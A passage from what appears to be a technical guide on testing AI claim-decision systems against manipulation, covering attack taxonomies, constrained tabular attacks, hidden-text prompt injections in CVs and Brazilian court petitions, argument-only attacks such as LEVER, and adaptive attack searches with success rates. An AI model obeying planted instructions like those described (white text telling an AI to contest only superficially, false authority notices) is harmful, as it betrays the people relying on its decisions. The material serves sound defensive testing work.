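- *False but plausible facts.* The claimant gives a wrong cause, date or amount that could easily be true.

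AI 100-2, the taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US standards institute NIST, divides the subject differently. Its 2025 edition separates predictive systems from generative ones, then sorts attacks by the attacker's goals and other criteria. It classes altering the input to an already trained scoring model as an evasion attack. A claimant whose letter contains commands for a language model carries out an indirect prompt injection, indirect because she reaches the model only through material it processes. A neighbour's opinion fits neither term well, since it goes to a language model but contains no command. Typed decision models are also hard to classify, because they are built like generative systems but used like predictive ones.

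NIST's goals are easier to apply. An attack that causes a wrong approval damages the system's integrity, and one that overloads the human reviewers with doubtful cases damages its availability. The taxonomy also covers poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. Poisoning could matter to an insurer that retrains its system on its own decided claims, but a hostile test set won't detect it.

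Once the insurer has the families and the threat model, it can draw up a coverage table. The table below shows how many of the 40 techniques the testers applied to each field.

| Field | Who writes it | Wording | Argument or opinion | Planted instruction | Options | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description on the form | Claimant or agent | 4 | 4 | 3 | – | 3 |
| Covering letter | Claimant or agent | 2 | 4 | 3 | – | 1 |
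| Invoice and attachments | Repairer or claimant | 1 | 1 | 5 | – | 4 |
| Tick-boxes, dates, amounts | Claimant or agent | – | – | – | – | 5 |
| Policy record, claims history | Insurer | – | – | – | – | – |
| Question and options | Insurer | – | – | – | – | – |

Invoices get the most planted instructions because a PDF can hold text that people don't see.

The options column is empty because claimants can't reorder the options in the insurer's question. The insurer should still check whether reordering them changes decisions, but the result measures the system's stability and doesn't belong in the attack success rate. It would belong there if outsiders could influence the order. For example, if the system chose the most reasonable of three repair quotes, a firm might influence the order by submitting its quote first.

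The row for the policy record also needs cases if the system reads notes that contain claimants' words. Insurers' records often include such notes, for example when a call handler types out what a caller said, and they give claimants a way to put text in that field.

### Changing a row of numbers

A claimant submits a form, and the insurer's software converts it into a row of numbers, x, which is the scoring model's input. A program can search for a small change to the row's columns, δ, that makes the model approve x + δ. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the rows the feature space and the real objects, here the claims, the problem space. In most settings the computation from claim to row can't be reversed, and an altered row may match no claim that anyone could send.

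Suppose the model treats late reports as suspicious, and the search lowers the column "days from damage to report" from 40 to 2. The claimant can't edit that column directly, but she could give a date of damage 38 days later than the true one. This would also change how long she appears to have held the policy before the damage, and which week's weather the insurer compares with her story. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features. They may help the attack or make it fail, and a search that only edits the row doesn't account for them.

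Pierazzi and colleagues list four kinds of constraint that an attack on real objects has to meet. They had software in mind, but all four carry over to claims:

- *Available transformations* are the changes the attacker can make. A claimant can add a paragraph to her letter but can't delete an earlier claim.
- *Preserved semantics* means that the altered object still does what it did before. Malware must still do its damage, and the worn-out boiler must still be a worn-out boiler, so that refusal is still the right outcome.
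- *Plausibility* means that a person who inspects the object would find nothing odd. If no person will ever look at the claim, the attacker can ignore this, so a test for full automation should include some implausible cases.
- *Robustness to preprocessing* means that the change survives the ordinary steps before the model. Tiny text in the margin of an invoice has no effect if the scanner crops the margin.

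The constraints rule out many theoretical attacks but leave plenty that work. In experiments on a collection of 170,000 apps, Pierazzi and colleagues disguised malicious Android apps by automatically transplanting program code into them. The disguised apps evaded a well-known malware classifier and a hardened version of it, and each took on average a few minutes to make.

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) applied constraints of this kind to tabular data on loans, phishing links, botnet traffic, malware and survival in intensive care. For each dataset, they specified relations that the columns must obey. In the phishing data, for instance, the host name can't be longer than the whole web address. Their attack combined a search that follows the model's gradients, the directions in which a small change moves its output most, with a genetic algorithm that breeds new candidates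 from the best ones so far. The attack could move a row only a limited distance, and a row that broke a constraint counted as a failed attack.

The loan data came from the American company Lending Club. The attack tried to turn refusals into approvals, and 19 columns that the lender controls stayed fixed. These are the results for five neural networks with ordinary training:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
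|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% |
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% |

The clean scores lie within about three points of each other, while the scores under attack range from 0% to 54%. STG has the lowest clean accuracy and by far the highest accuracy under attack, so a lender that chose on clean accuracy would have rejected it first. Adversarial training, which adds attacked rows to the training data, raised TabTransformer's clean accuracy to 73.9% and its accuracy under attack to 70.3%, but it reduced STG's clean accuracy to 15.6% and TabNet's to zero.

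Simonetto and colleagues also ran attacks that ignored the constraints. For models with ordinary training, resistance to these attacks was unrelated to resistance to attacks that respected the constraints. Many of the rows that an unconstrained attack tries are impossible, which makes a weak model look strong.

A lender shouldn't read these percentages as rates for real applicants. The attack used the model's internals, which borrowers can't see. It also limited changes by mathematical distance, which is a poor guide to how hard a change is to make. A borrower can overstate her income in a second, but a longer credit history takes years. The data also has the selective labels problem, because it contains only loans that Lending Club had approved.

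### Lying, gaming and improving

Not every possible alteration is an attack. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. If a school used the number of books to select pupils, parents could fill an attic with unread ones. Hardt and colleagues call this gaming, the use of methods that, "while not dishonest or against the rules", give an unintended advantage.

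The model is a game with two players. The first publishes a classifier. The second starts with a true input x and may switch to another input y at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 1 to the second player and rejection is worth −1, so a second player facing rejection gains 2 by getting accepted and switches whenever c(x, y) is less than 2. The first player wants the final decision to match the correct decision for the original input x.

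That rule works for unread books, which don't make a child a better pupil, but not for a borrower who pays off her credit card because she has heard that lenders like low balances. She is now a safer borrower and the lender should approve her, but under the rule the correct decision would still depend on her old balance. If testers put her in the hostile set with "refuse" as the expected outcome, they would penalise a system for correctly approving her.

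The insurer's testers need to make the same distinction. A claimant who ticks "burst pipe" for a worn-out boiler is lying, so her claim belongs in the hostile set. If another claimant hears that claims with a plumber's report are more likely to succeed and commissions an honest one, she has improved her evidence. Her claim belongs in the clean set, labelled with whatever outcome the policy gives it.

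Gaming is harder to classify. Someone might, without lying, split a £2,600 repair into two claims so that both fall below the £2,000 limit for automatic decisions. Whether this counts as an attack depends on whether the policy treats the repair as one claim, so the insurer has to decide that before anyone writes test cases.

### Attempts that came to light

Many articles, including a law firm's note on Mondaq, repeat the claim that about 1% of CVs contain hidden text meant for screening software. The figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who examined 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ, where one of them works. Their detector flagged 2,030 CVs. It looked for text that a person couldn't see, such as letters in the colour of the page, then used a language model to classify whether somebody had hidden it on purpose.

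The true share could be somewhat lower or a good deal higher. When the team checked samples by hand, about 86% of the detector's alarms were right, which would lower the share to roughly 0.9%. They also read 100 CVs that both this detector and a second one had passed, and found no hidden text. But that result is still compatible with hidden text in up to about 3% of the CVs that both detectors passed.

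Duke University's notice about the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, calls the finds hidden instructions and says the trend is accelerating, but the paper doesn't support either claim very well. In the dataset that goes back to 2019, the share of CVs with such finds was 0.6% to 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% by late 2025. The number of such CVs on hireEZ's matching service kept growing because more people applied.

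More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained hidden lists of skills, invented experience and similar content rather than instructions. The paper's percentages imply that about 140 of the 196,682 CVs, or one in 1,400, contained a planted instruction. A hostile set of only planted instructions would therefore miss most of what applicants to a CV screening system actually do. Two widely used detectors also miss most of this content. In a test with 100 doctored CVs among 10,000, PromptGuard found five and PromptArmor seven. A third detector, DataSentinel, found 87, but only by flagging nearly every CV.

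Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants prefer hidden content to instructions because many screening systems first sort a CV into fields such as skills and experience, then match those against the job, and an instruction fits none of the fields. *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark for CV screening, likewise treats invented qualifications as potentially the more reliable attack. It also cites experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved a candidate's rank when few others used it but stopped working when many did. That limit applies to candidates, who compete with each other, but not to insurance claims, which the insurer judges one by one against a policy.

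Planted instructions turn up in Brazilian courts. In May 2026 a labour judge in Parauapebas fined two lawyers R$84,200, or 10% of the value of the claim, over a petition containing white text on a white page. O Dia's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem* (2026) reports that the text instructed any AI to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge its documents. The court's own AI tool, Galileu, flagged the text and blocked it. The lawyers said they had wanted to protect their client from AI. Centrum.cz's *Advokátky schovaly do soudního spisu tajný příkaz pro soudní AI* reports that the bar association suspended both lawyers, then lifted one suspension because a technical check did not confirm that this lawyer had handled the electronic file.

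Other cases soon followed. Correio Braziliense's *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (2026) describes a petition in São Paulo whose hidden text told AI agents to grant free legal aid and an urgent order. The lawyer filed it in 2025, but the court did not find the text until May 2026. In Minas Gerais, the opposing side's law firm found a hidden command on all 20 pages of an appeal. Brazil's National Council of Justice sent the courts a technical note on hidden commands in June, and in October the Superior Court of Justice fined the lawyers behind another such brief. Outside the courts, Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* reports hidden requests for favourable reviews in 17 papers.

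These attempts resemble the boiler owner's. They took little effort, their writers had little or no chance to observe the system, and most relied on text that people couldn't see. The insurer can learn from them which techniques to include, but not how often such techniques succeed, because these are only the attempts that somebody noticed.

### Where the cases come from

Past incidents give the most realistic cases, so the insurer should search its archive for them before writing its own. It will probably find few, and they won't be a fair sample, just as the known frauds aren't.

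Human testers can supply what the archive lacks, especially if they know the trade. A fraud investigator, for example, knows which lies about boilers sound true. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026) uses a hand-made test with three invented CVs: an ideal candidate with a doctorate in computational linguistics, a decent runner-up, and a supermarket cashier who is plainly the worst fit. The cashier's CV contains hidden commands, in a simple version and a more elaborate one. The result is easy to interpret because nobody could dispute the expected outcome. But real attackers are often nearer the borderline, where a small manipulation is enough to change the decision, so the insurer also needs base cases that the system decides correctly by a narrow margin.

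Testers can start from existing lists of attack techniques. *SoK* (2026), which presents a catalogue of prompt injections called PIAtlas, draws on an earlier list of 35 techniques that practitioners use. It separates the techniques that shape an attack's content from search tactics, such as asking the model again until the answer changes. Only the content techniques belong in a coverage table, because search tactics concern how hard the attacker tries.

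Templates apply a technique to many claims by inserting the same text into each base case. This makes it easy to put the same number of cases in every cell of the table and to compare techniques. But developers can learn to recognise the inserted text, and the system then passes the test but fails when the text is paraphrased.

A language model can quickly write thousands of cases in different words, so they don't all share a fixed phrase. Some may use techniques that no tester thought of, but the model can also repeat the same few techniques.

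### Counting techniques as well as cases

He et al. noticed this repetition when they compared two programs that generate attacks, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each trains a language model by rewarding it whenever one of its attacks works. The targets were AI agents, which read material such as emails and then act on a user's behalf. An attack succeeded if it made the agent do the attacker's task.

Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection and tried three attacks from other sources on 40 new tasks. They repeated this with a second model, Llama-8B, and a second way of retraining, in which the model copies recorded correct actions. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 40, that the most successful of the three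 attacks hijacked.

| Model and retraining | After RL-Hammer's attacks | After PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, copying | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, and Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* leads with that result. Two of the three, both on Llama-8B, are weak evidence because the collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks) and the differences were only one task and two tasks. The main evidence is the eight-task gap in the first row. Still, nearly 3,000 extra attacks brought no clear benefit in either comparison on Qwen3-4B, which needs explaining.

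He et al. think that the extra attacks were mostly the same techniques applied to more tasks. Once a program finds a technique that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, the reward encourages the program to keep using it. Both programs had measures to encourage variety, but these were based on the text of the attacks rather than the technique. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it satisfied theirs by changing capital letters and wording or by adding irrelevant sentences. Different names, addresses and account numbers also make two texts look different when the technique is identical.

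To test the idea, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack works, leaving out the details of the task. An algorithm then reduced the descriptions to a short list of recurring techniques. Another language model rated how well the list explained attacks from an outside source, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. If a collection of attacks keeps gaining new techniques as it grows, its score should rise. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, and PISmith's stopped rising or fell after the first two of nine stages. A third program, PIPETTE, which earns an extra reward for attacks that the list can't explain, reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same two models.

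This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The outside attacks all came from one source. According to Help Net Security, the team hasn't checked the language model's ratings against human judgment and doesn't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause.

The study is about training, but repetition does at least as much harm in a test. Suppose 360 of the insurer's 400 hostile cases are rewordings of the neighbour's remark, and the other 40 cover ten further techniques, with four cases each. Suppose also that the system decides every base case correctly and is never swayed by the neighbour's remark, but changes its decision in half of the other 40 cases. The attack success rate is then 20 out of 400, or 5%, but the average of the rates for the eleven techniques is about 45%. An attacker who can try several techniques will soon find one that works, and the insurer could not tell this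 from the 5% figure.

A person can sort 400 cases. For each case, the tester writes one sentence on how the alteration is supposed to change the decision, leaving out names and amounts, and a colleague groups the sentences without seeing the cases. The number of groups depends on how finely the colleague divides them. For example, *SoK* classifies a single entry in the practitioners' list, a command in capital letters that claims special authority, as a combination of two techniques. A count of 40 techniques therefore means little without the list of them, and so does a vendor's report that its system withstood thousands of attacks.

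The insurer should also withhold some techniques from its developers, as it does with the final test claims. Tests by He and colleagues likewise used attacks that neither program had supplied.

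## Settling the correct outcome of a hostile case

If a system changes its decision on a hostile case, the change is an error only if the correct outcome stayed the same. Some additions to a claim change the correct outcome, so the insurer can't assume that the base case's outcome still applies.

### Three additions to one boiler claim

The policy on the worn-out boiler covers frost damage and burst pipes but not wear and tear, so the expected outcome of the base case is to refuse the claim.

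In one hostile version, the claimant adds the neighbour's opinion, which leaves that outcome unchanged, so a system that now pays has flipped.

In another version, she adds a plumber's report, with photographs, saying that the boiler worked until a pipe above it burst and flooded it. If the report is genuine, she has added a material fact and the insurer should pay, so the system should switch from refusing to paying.

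In a third version, she writes that frost cracked the boiler but sends no report, and the photographs don't show the part that would have cracked. Frost damage is covered, so a refusal could be wrong, but a payment would rest on her word alone. The correct outcome is to refer the claim to a person.

When a hostile addition changes the correct outcome, a tester who counts every changed decision as a flip records a correct change as a successful attack and a wrongly unchanged decision as resistance. Suppose a system decides 100 base cases correctly and changes its decision on 20 of the hostile versions, an apparent attack success rate of 20%. Reviewers then find that 14 of the additions changed the correct outcome. The system correctly changed its decision on eight of those and wrongly kept it on the other six. That leaves 12 flips among 86 valid hostile cases, or 14%, plus six errors that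 the first count recorded as successful resistance.

False facts need particular care, and 13 of the insurer's 40 techniques use them. If the plumber's report is a perfect forgery and nothing else in the file contradicts it, a careful handler would pay too. Labelling that case "refuse" would penalise the system for missing information that isn't in the file. The testers should either include a contradiction in the file, such as an invoice dated before the supposed flood, or set "refer" as the expected outcome because the insurer's rules require someone to ring the plumber.

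### Ways to fix the expected outcome

The easiest method is to use only alterations that should not change the correct outcome. *FlipJev* (2026), a study of short texts appended to a model's input, does this and treats changes of meaning as a separate kind of attack. Adding the neighbour's remark meets this condition, but rewording can change the outcome by accident. If a policy covers "sudden" leaks, replacing "a sudden leak" with "a leak" removes the fact that decides the claim. Because of this risk, Hu and colleagues reviewed their altered questions before using them.

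A program can calculate the outcome for conditions on amounts and dates. The insurer can write the £2,000 limit, the policy dates and the excess as code, then run the code on every altered claim. This produces thousands of cases with reliable answers for little effort, though code can't determine whether a photograph shows wear and tear.

Such questions need a blind human review. Two reviewers each read the altered claim and the policy without seeing the base case, its outcome, the attack technique or any system's decision, and a third settles disagreements. At ten minutes a claim, the first two reviewers would need about 133 hours in total for the 400 cases. All 400 should be reviewed, because reviewing only the cases on which a system changed its decision would miss every case where the decision should have changed and didn't.

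Language models can screen altered cases much faster than people can. Two or more models decide each case independently, and the tester keeps it only if they all reach the expected outcome. People still need to check a sample, because the models can make the same mistakes.

For borderline claims, the test set can accept more than one outcome, such as "refuse or refer". But a system that refers every claim will be scored as correct on all such cases, so the insurer should report how often each system refers claims.

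### How much a label check removes

In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much review by models changes the result. They took their tasks from TypeSafe's examples, public software projects and established datasets. The tasks include filtering spam, choosing a tool for a request, routing customer messages, assessing security incidents, judging whether a robot arm has a secure grip, and predicting whether a price will rise. The remaining tasks are sentiment and exam questions.

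They used ten kinds of text attack. Eight edit the text, for example by misspelling words, replacing them with near-synonyms, rephrasing sentences or adding a distracting sentence. The ninth alters sensor readings within set bounds, and the tenth inserts an instruction. For the first nine, they used feedback from Jev to build 10,093 altered versions of 1,332 samples, then gave the same versions to five other decision models.

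Changing one letter in a film review turned "god awful" into "god aiful". Any reader would still call the review negative, but four of the six models now classified it as positive. Jev's probability for "negative" fell from 100% to 12%.

For many other edits, it was less clear that the reference answer was still correct. Lan and colleagues had two outside models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answer each altered question without seeing the reference answer. An edit passed only if both gave the reference answer. The table shows the share of originally correct samples on which at least one edit caused a wrong answer, first counting all edits and then only those that passed.

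| Model | All edits | Edits that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 69.7% | 36.6% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% |

The check nearly halved Jev's measured attack success rate and changed the ranking enough that an organisation that skipped it could have bought the wrong model. Bosun looked the most robust before the check but second worst after it, while AutoTrust moved from third-lowest to lowest.

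The effect varied widely by task and attack. On a passage-selection task built around negation, Jev's rate fell from 98.0% to 20.4%, probably because changing one word can easily reverse the meaning. On the robot-arm task, the rate after the check fell from 80.8% to 3.8% for an attack that swaps words, but only from 48.7% to 33.3% for one that misspells them.

The 36.6% may not be Jev's true rate, because the check can also reject valid edits. If GPT-5 mini would have got the original question wrong, its wrong answer to the altered one isn't evidence that the edit is invalid. This probably matters for the price forecasts, since Jev itself got only 71 of 120 right before any attack. The 36.6% also counts samples with no passing edits as resisted. Among samples with at least one passing edit, Jev's rate was 42.9%. The attack programs didn't use the check when searching for edits that fooled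 Jev, so a search restricted to valid edits might find more.

For the final test sets, Lan and colleagues favoured attacks that had fooled several of the six models. GPT-5 then compared each edited text with the original and rejected any edit that changed a fact, quantity or condition, even where the two outside models had given the reference answer. People made the final decision on every text edit. The sensor changes went through only the label check, because their numbers are meant to change. The planted instructions were exempt from these checks on the grounds that an instruction adds no evidence. This is reasonable as long as the planted text contains nothing else.

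This left 141 edits and 374 planted instructions. Lan and colleagues tested them on 30 model configurations, 24 of which had not been used to choose the attacks. All 30 lost accuracy on both sets. On the edits, Jev's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 27.0%, and that of OpenAI's Decisions service fell from 91.4% to 77.9%. The comparison is unfair to Jev because the programs had built the edits against it, and the selection favoured attacks that worked on Jev and five other configurations.

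Attack success rate needs to be reported alongside accuracy on the unaltered questions. GLiNER2.5-Decide had the lowest attack success rate on the edits, with only 11.4% of its correct answers changing to wrong ones, but it had answered just half of the unaltered questions correctly. Planted instructions changed 55.3% of its correct answers to the one the attacker wanted.

### Can an argument alone change the right answer?

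The insurer could skip much of this review if it could show in advance that a type of addition never changes the correct outcome. In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) propose one such type, comments that add no facts.

Wang and colleagues define the correct decision, D\*, as a rule R applied to the facts F, so that D\* = R(F). The rule comes from the question put to the model, and the facts come from the case record. Only authorised sources, such as a designated reviewer, may change those facts. A change of decision is legitimate if it results from an authorised change of facts, and they call every other change a manipulation. If an outsider's comment adds no fact, R and F stay the same, and so does D\*. So if a model was right without the comment and changes its decision because of it, the new decision is wrong, and nobody has to judge it on its merits to establish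 that.

Earlier attacks often fail to meet this condition. JevOut, for example, inserts sentences into the record and may invent specific facts. When Wang and colleagues ran it on 221 questions that Jev had answered correctly, it changed 125 answers (56.6%). A separate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, found new facts in 99 of those 125 cases. Only 24 cases passed all of its checks (10.9% of the 221). Some of the other changed answers may still have been wrong, but the success of the attack isn't enough to show that.

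Their own attack, LEVER, adds as many as ten comments, each labelled as external. A language model writes them using four kinds of argument: reinterpreting a fact in the record, adding a step of reasoning, proposing another reading of the question's criterion, or arguing that a wrong option has better support. A verifier that isn't given the right answer rejects any comment that adds a fact, contradicts the record or dictates an answer. In one example, two comments presented the phrase "best enjoyed by frat boys" in a sarcastic film review as praise, and Jev's rating moved from negative to neutral.

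LEVER changed 75 of 216 correct Jev decisions, or 34.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol confirmed that the comments in 65 of these broke none of the rules, and counting only those gives 30.1%. Both figures include only changes that passed the decision boundary by at least a tenth of the scale. If every crossing counted, the rate would be 44.9%. Wang and colleagues sent the 75 successful cases to Jev five more times, and 72 gave a wrong answer every time.

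The experiment is good evidence that argument alone can move Jev. The claim that every such change is an error needs more scrutiny.

Under the definition, correcting a wrong decision can count as manipulation. Suppose a policy ended on 1 April and a claimant enters the date of damage as 5/3 in a field marked "day first". The system reads this as 3 May and refuses the claim. A repairer then comments that the damage happened on 5 March, as the form shows. He has added no fact, and the system should now approve the claim, but his comment is still a manipulation because he isn't an authorised source. Wang and colleagues accept that their proposed defence would block such comments, and suggest sending them through an authorised reviewer. Their attack results mostly avoid the problem because they include only decisions that matched the benchmark's answers, though some of those answers may be wrong.

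A more serious objection is that R and F don't always determine one answer. Suppose the policy excludes "gradual deterioration" and the boiler corroded within months because the installer fitted a joint badly. The claimant argues that the exclusion is meant for ordinary ageing. She adds no fact, but a court might agree with her. Lawyers often argue about how a rule applies to agreed facts, and a judge who changes her mind after a good argument hasn't necessarily made a mistake. In such a case, the claim that D\* can't change assumes that there was only one correct answer from the start.

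The results partly fit this objection. After GPT-6.1 Sol's check, LEVER's success rate was 59.7% on questions that need an overall judgment of a long story, but 17.6% on yes/no questions about a passage and 15.5% on ratings of reviews. Arguments about how to read the criterion accounted for 62% of the successes that needed only one comment. Wang and colleagues think the attack works best where a question leaves its criterion open. But when they removed those arguments, LEVER still changed 15 of 58 decisions, down from 20. The objection probably means the 34.7% is too high, but it doesn't explain the whole result.

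In a human audit, two graduate students examined 30 random successes from each of three attacks. Both found a new fact in 17 of the JevOut cases and in none of the LEVER cases. Their agreement on new facts was high, with a kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also judged whether the added text would change the correct decision, but kappa for that question was only 0.08, and clearer instructions raised it only to 0.14. Kappa can be low when nearly all the answers are the same, so this doesn't prove that the students were guessing. But it means the audit gives much stronger support to the claim that LEVER adds no facts than to the claim that the correct decision never changes.

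The insurer can still use the principle for part of its hostile set. Two reviewers first decide the base case separately. If they agree and can point to the policy wording that settles it, adding a comment with no new facts should not change the outcome. If they disagree, the case needs a range of acceptable outcomes or a fresh review of the altered version.

### Cases in which the outcome should change

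If a hostile set contains only alterations that should not change the outcome, a system can get a perfect attack success rate of zero by ignoring everything a claimant adds to the file. That system would also wrongly refuse the claimant who adds a plumber's report that is genuine.

Contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues described in 2020, are small groups of nearly identical cases with different correct outcomes. The tester alters a detail that should change the outcome and checks whether the system's decision also changes.

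Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionPivot*, built 7,800 such cases for decision models. They wrote 13 programs that each produce one type of case, such as whether a user may open a folder or whether a room booking clashes with another. Each program also calculates the answers. For each type, an author who had not read the program wrote a separate solver, and its answers matched the program's answers on all 600 cases. At least two people also screened each case for unclear wording.

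In one pair, a shopper wants an item whose price plus shipping is below 500.84 Swedish kronor. The price is 476.80. With shipping at 24.03, the total is 500.83, so the correct answer is yes. With shipping at 24.05, it is 500.85, so the correct answer is no. A model called Perplexity Decider gave "yes" a probability of 0.86 in the first case and 0.84 in the second. It ranked the two cases correctly but answered yes to both. Across 2,400 yes/no pairs, it ranked 92.3% correctly and got both answers right in 74.1%.

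Zhuang and colleagues count a group of cases as solved only if the model gets every case in it right, which exposes shortcuts that ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal. In one type of case, the model must say whether an edit to a contract changes the answer for a particular customer. Someone who ignored the customer's facts could get 66.7% of these cases right but would solve only one of the 201 groups. Jev answered 63.9% of all cases correctly but solved only 31.0% of the groups. Random guessing would give 39.6% and 16.1%. Two other models had similar scores on a collection of public tests, 57.0 and 54.4, but solved 70.1% and 44.2% of the groups.

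In the task type closest to insurance, the system must decide whether a written policy requires it to approve, deny or escalate a case. The policies have 4, 8 or 12 rules, with exceptions and a statement of which rule takes precedence. Here the cases in a group share a policy and can differ in more than one detail. Perplexity Decider solved 97.5% of these groups, but only 33.8% of the groups that required it to put a queue of cases in order. The insurer should therefore check the result for the task most like its own before it checks the average.

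Zhuang and colleagues also developed the highest-scoring model, which got 86.9% of groups correct, so its lead needs independent confirmation. The cases are synthetic, and some models scored badly because they couldn't accept long inputs.

DecisionPivot doesn't measure resistance to attack, because its cases aren't meant to mislead. But the insurer can add contrast versions to its hostile base cases. Each group would then hold the claim for the worn-out boiler, the same claim with the neighbour's remark, and the same claim with the genuine plumber's report. The correct outcome is to refuse the first two and approve the third. A system will wrongly approve the second if it accepts any added evidence, and wrongly refuse the third if it ignores all of it.

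### When a model has to judge written text

Software can check whether a system's decision matches the expected one, but some systems also write text, such as a letter explaining a refusal. Testers then have to determine whether the letter misstates the policy, and many use another language model, known as a model judge, to do this.

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit published in March 2026, tested automated judges on attacks against chat models. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. People then labelled 6,642 of the responses that one judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. The paper's counts imply that people considered only 1,437 of these harmful, or about 22%.

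The researchers then compared four other safety judges with the human labels. On a balanced set, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges did only slightly better on average. One judge was right on 45% of one model's responses to plain harmful requests and on 58% of another's. For some types of request, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently wrong, so a vote among them would not have helped.

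These results understate the judges' accuracy on all responses because people labelled only those that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. But the flagged responses determine the reported attack success rate. In one comparison, the attack with the highest apparent success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. That attack tries many variations, which gives a judge more chances to raise a false alarm.

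The audit covers open-ended text about harmful requests, so its error rates don't carry over to the label check in *DecisionRobust*, where the models chose from fixed answers. The audit's finding of shared errors is still a reason for people to check a sample of the cases where the models agree.

Testers can also measure a judge's accuracy before they rely on it. Wang and colleagues gave their verifier 30 comments with known answers, 20 of which broke the rules. It caught all 20 but also rejected three of the ten good ones, so its errors made LEVER look weaker than it was. An insurer could test a judge the same way, by planting known mistakes in refusal letters.

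Reviewers also need to check letters that the judge passed. Suppose a judge marks 50 of 400 letters as wrong, and reviewers confirm 30 of those. They then read a random 70 of the other 350 and find seven more wrong letters, which suggests about 35 in all 350. The best estimate is 65 wrong letters, compared with the 50 the judge marked and the 30 that remain if reviewers only remove false alarms.

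## How hard the attack searches

The insurer's 400 hostile claims are a fixed set, which the testers wrote once and give to every system unchanged. A real attacker who gets a refusal can rewrite the letter and try again. Adaptive search imitates this by trying many alterations of one base case and using the system's answers to choose the next. A fixed set is easy to rerun, so it is useful for checking whether a new version of a system is worse than the last. Adaptive search gives a better idea of what a determined attacker can achieve, but its success rate depends on the number of attempts and is hard to interpret without that number.

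### One search loop, step by step

In the latest version of JevAdvBench, Hu and colleagues run a separate search for each question and each attack technique. A language model, the generator, receives the unaltered question, its correct answer, the technique to use and, for some techniques, a wrong answer to aim for. It proposes up to 24 altered versions. A program sends each one to Jev and scores the reply by how close it comes to the boundary between a correct and a wrong decision, or how far past that boundary it goes. The program keeps the best version so far and returns all the proposals and their scores to the generator, which writes the next batch. The search stops when the best version passes the boundary by 0.1 or when the program reaches its query limit.

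Suppose the question is whether to pay for the worn-out boiler, and Jev gives "yes" a probability of 8%. The best proposal in the first round raises this to 31%, the best in the second to 47% and the best in the third to 64%. The search stops after 72 queries, because 64% is more than 10 percentage points past the 50% boundary. The first two rounds do not change the decision, but the generator uses their scores to choose which proposals to build on.

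A claimant sees only a payment or a refusal, so she can't distinguish an attempt that reached a probability of 47% from one that had no effect. But the first round of the attack doesn't depend on probabilities. An attacker can write 24 different texts, send them all and see whether any works, and a repair firm with 200 invoices a year could do something close to that.

Queries cost too little to deter attackers. Hu and colleagues paid about $0.41 to send Jev 11,368 requests for an earlier version of the benchmark. At that rate, 24 queries cost less than a tenth of a cent, though the attacker also has to pay for the generator.

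A tester should send the winning version again before counting it as a success. Jev's answers to identical requests vary slightly, so the highest of many scores is partly luck. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) searched with 24 further queries on each of 510 cases. The average probability of the attacker's chosen action rose by 4.1 percentage points during the search, but by 3.5 points in new calls. Hu and colleagues send each final version three more times and count a success only if at least two of the answers are wrong.

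### What the search adds in JevAdvBench

The 862 questions cover 71 scenarios, and the twelve attack techniques fall into four families. The searches produced 7,802 altered questions, and the review kept the 5,586 whose correct answers had not changed. Hu and colleagues then left out the 461 altered versions of questions that Jev had got wrong without an attack.

On the rest, the attacks flipped 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions. When the tester sent the identical question again, the answer turned wrong in 0.17% of calls (4 of 2,388). With a noise floor this low, chance explains almost none of the flips.

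| Family | Technique | Kept by the review | Attack success rate | Median queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Changed characters | 73.4% | 24.1% | 578 |
| Wording | Changed words | 69.5% | 9.1% | 109 |
| Wording | Rephrased sentence | 92.8% | 8.0% | 18 |
| Context | Irrelevant background | 43.0% | 67.4% | 24 |
| Context | Someone's opinion or wish | 67.4% | 57.5% | 24 |
| Context | Flawed argument | 69.3% | 77.2% | 24 |
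| Planted instruction | Claim that the task has changed | 69.3% | 92.0% | 24 |
| Planted instruction | False notice from an authority | 89.4% | 86.1% | 24 |
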